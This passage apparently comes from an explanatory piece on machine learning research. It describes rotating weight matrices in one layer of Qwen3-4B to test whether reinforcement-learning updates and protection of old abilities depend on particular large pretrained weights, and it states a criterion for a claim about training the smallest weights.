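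Rotating a model's weights could also test whether the original large weights themselves matter. Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices in one layer of Qwen3-4B, which changed the individual weights but not the model's outputs. The positions that reinforcement learning then changed in that layer overlapped with those changed in the unedited model no more than expected by chance. The same rotation would change which weights are large. If training the smallest weights protected the rotated model as well as the original, the protection couldn't depend on the particular large weights from pretraining.

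Claim B would pass the main test if, at equal performance on the new task, training the smallest weights preserved more old ability than training randomly chosen weights, and the difference was larger than the variation between random draws.
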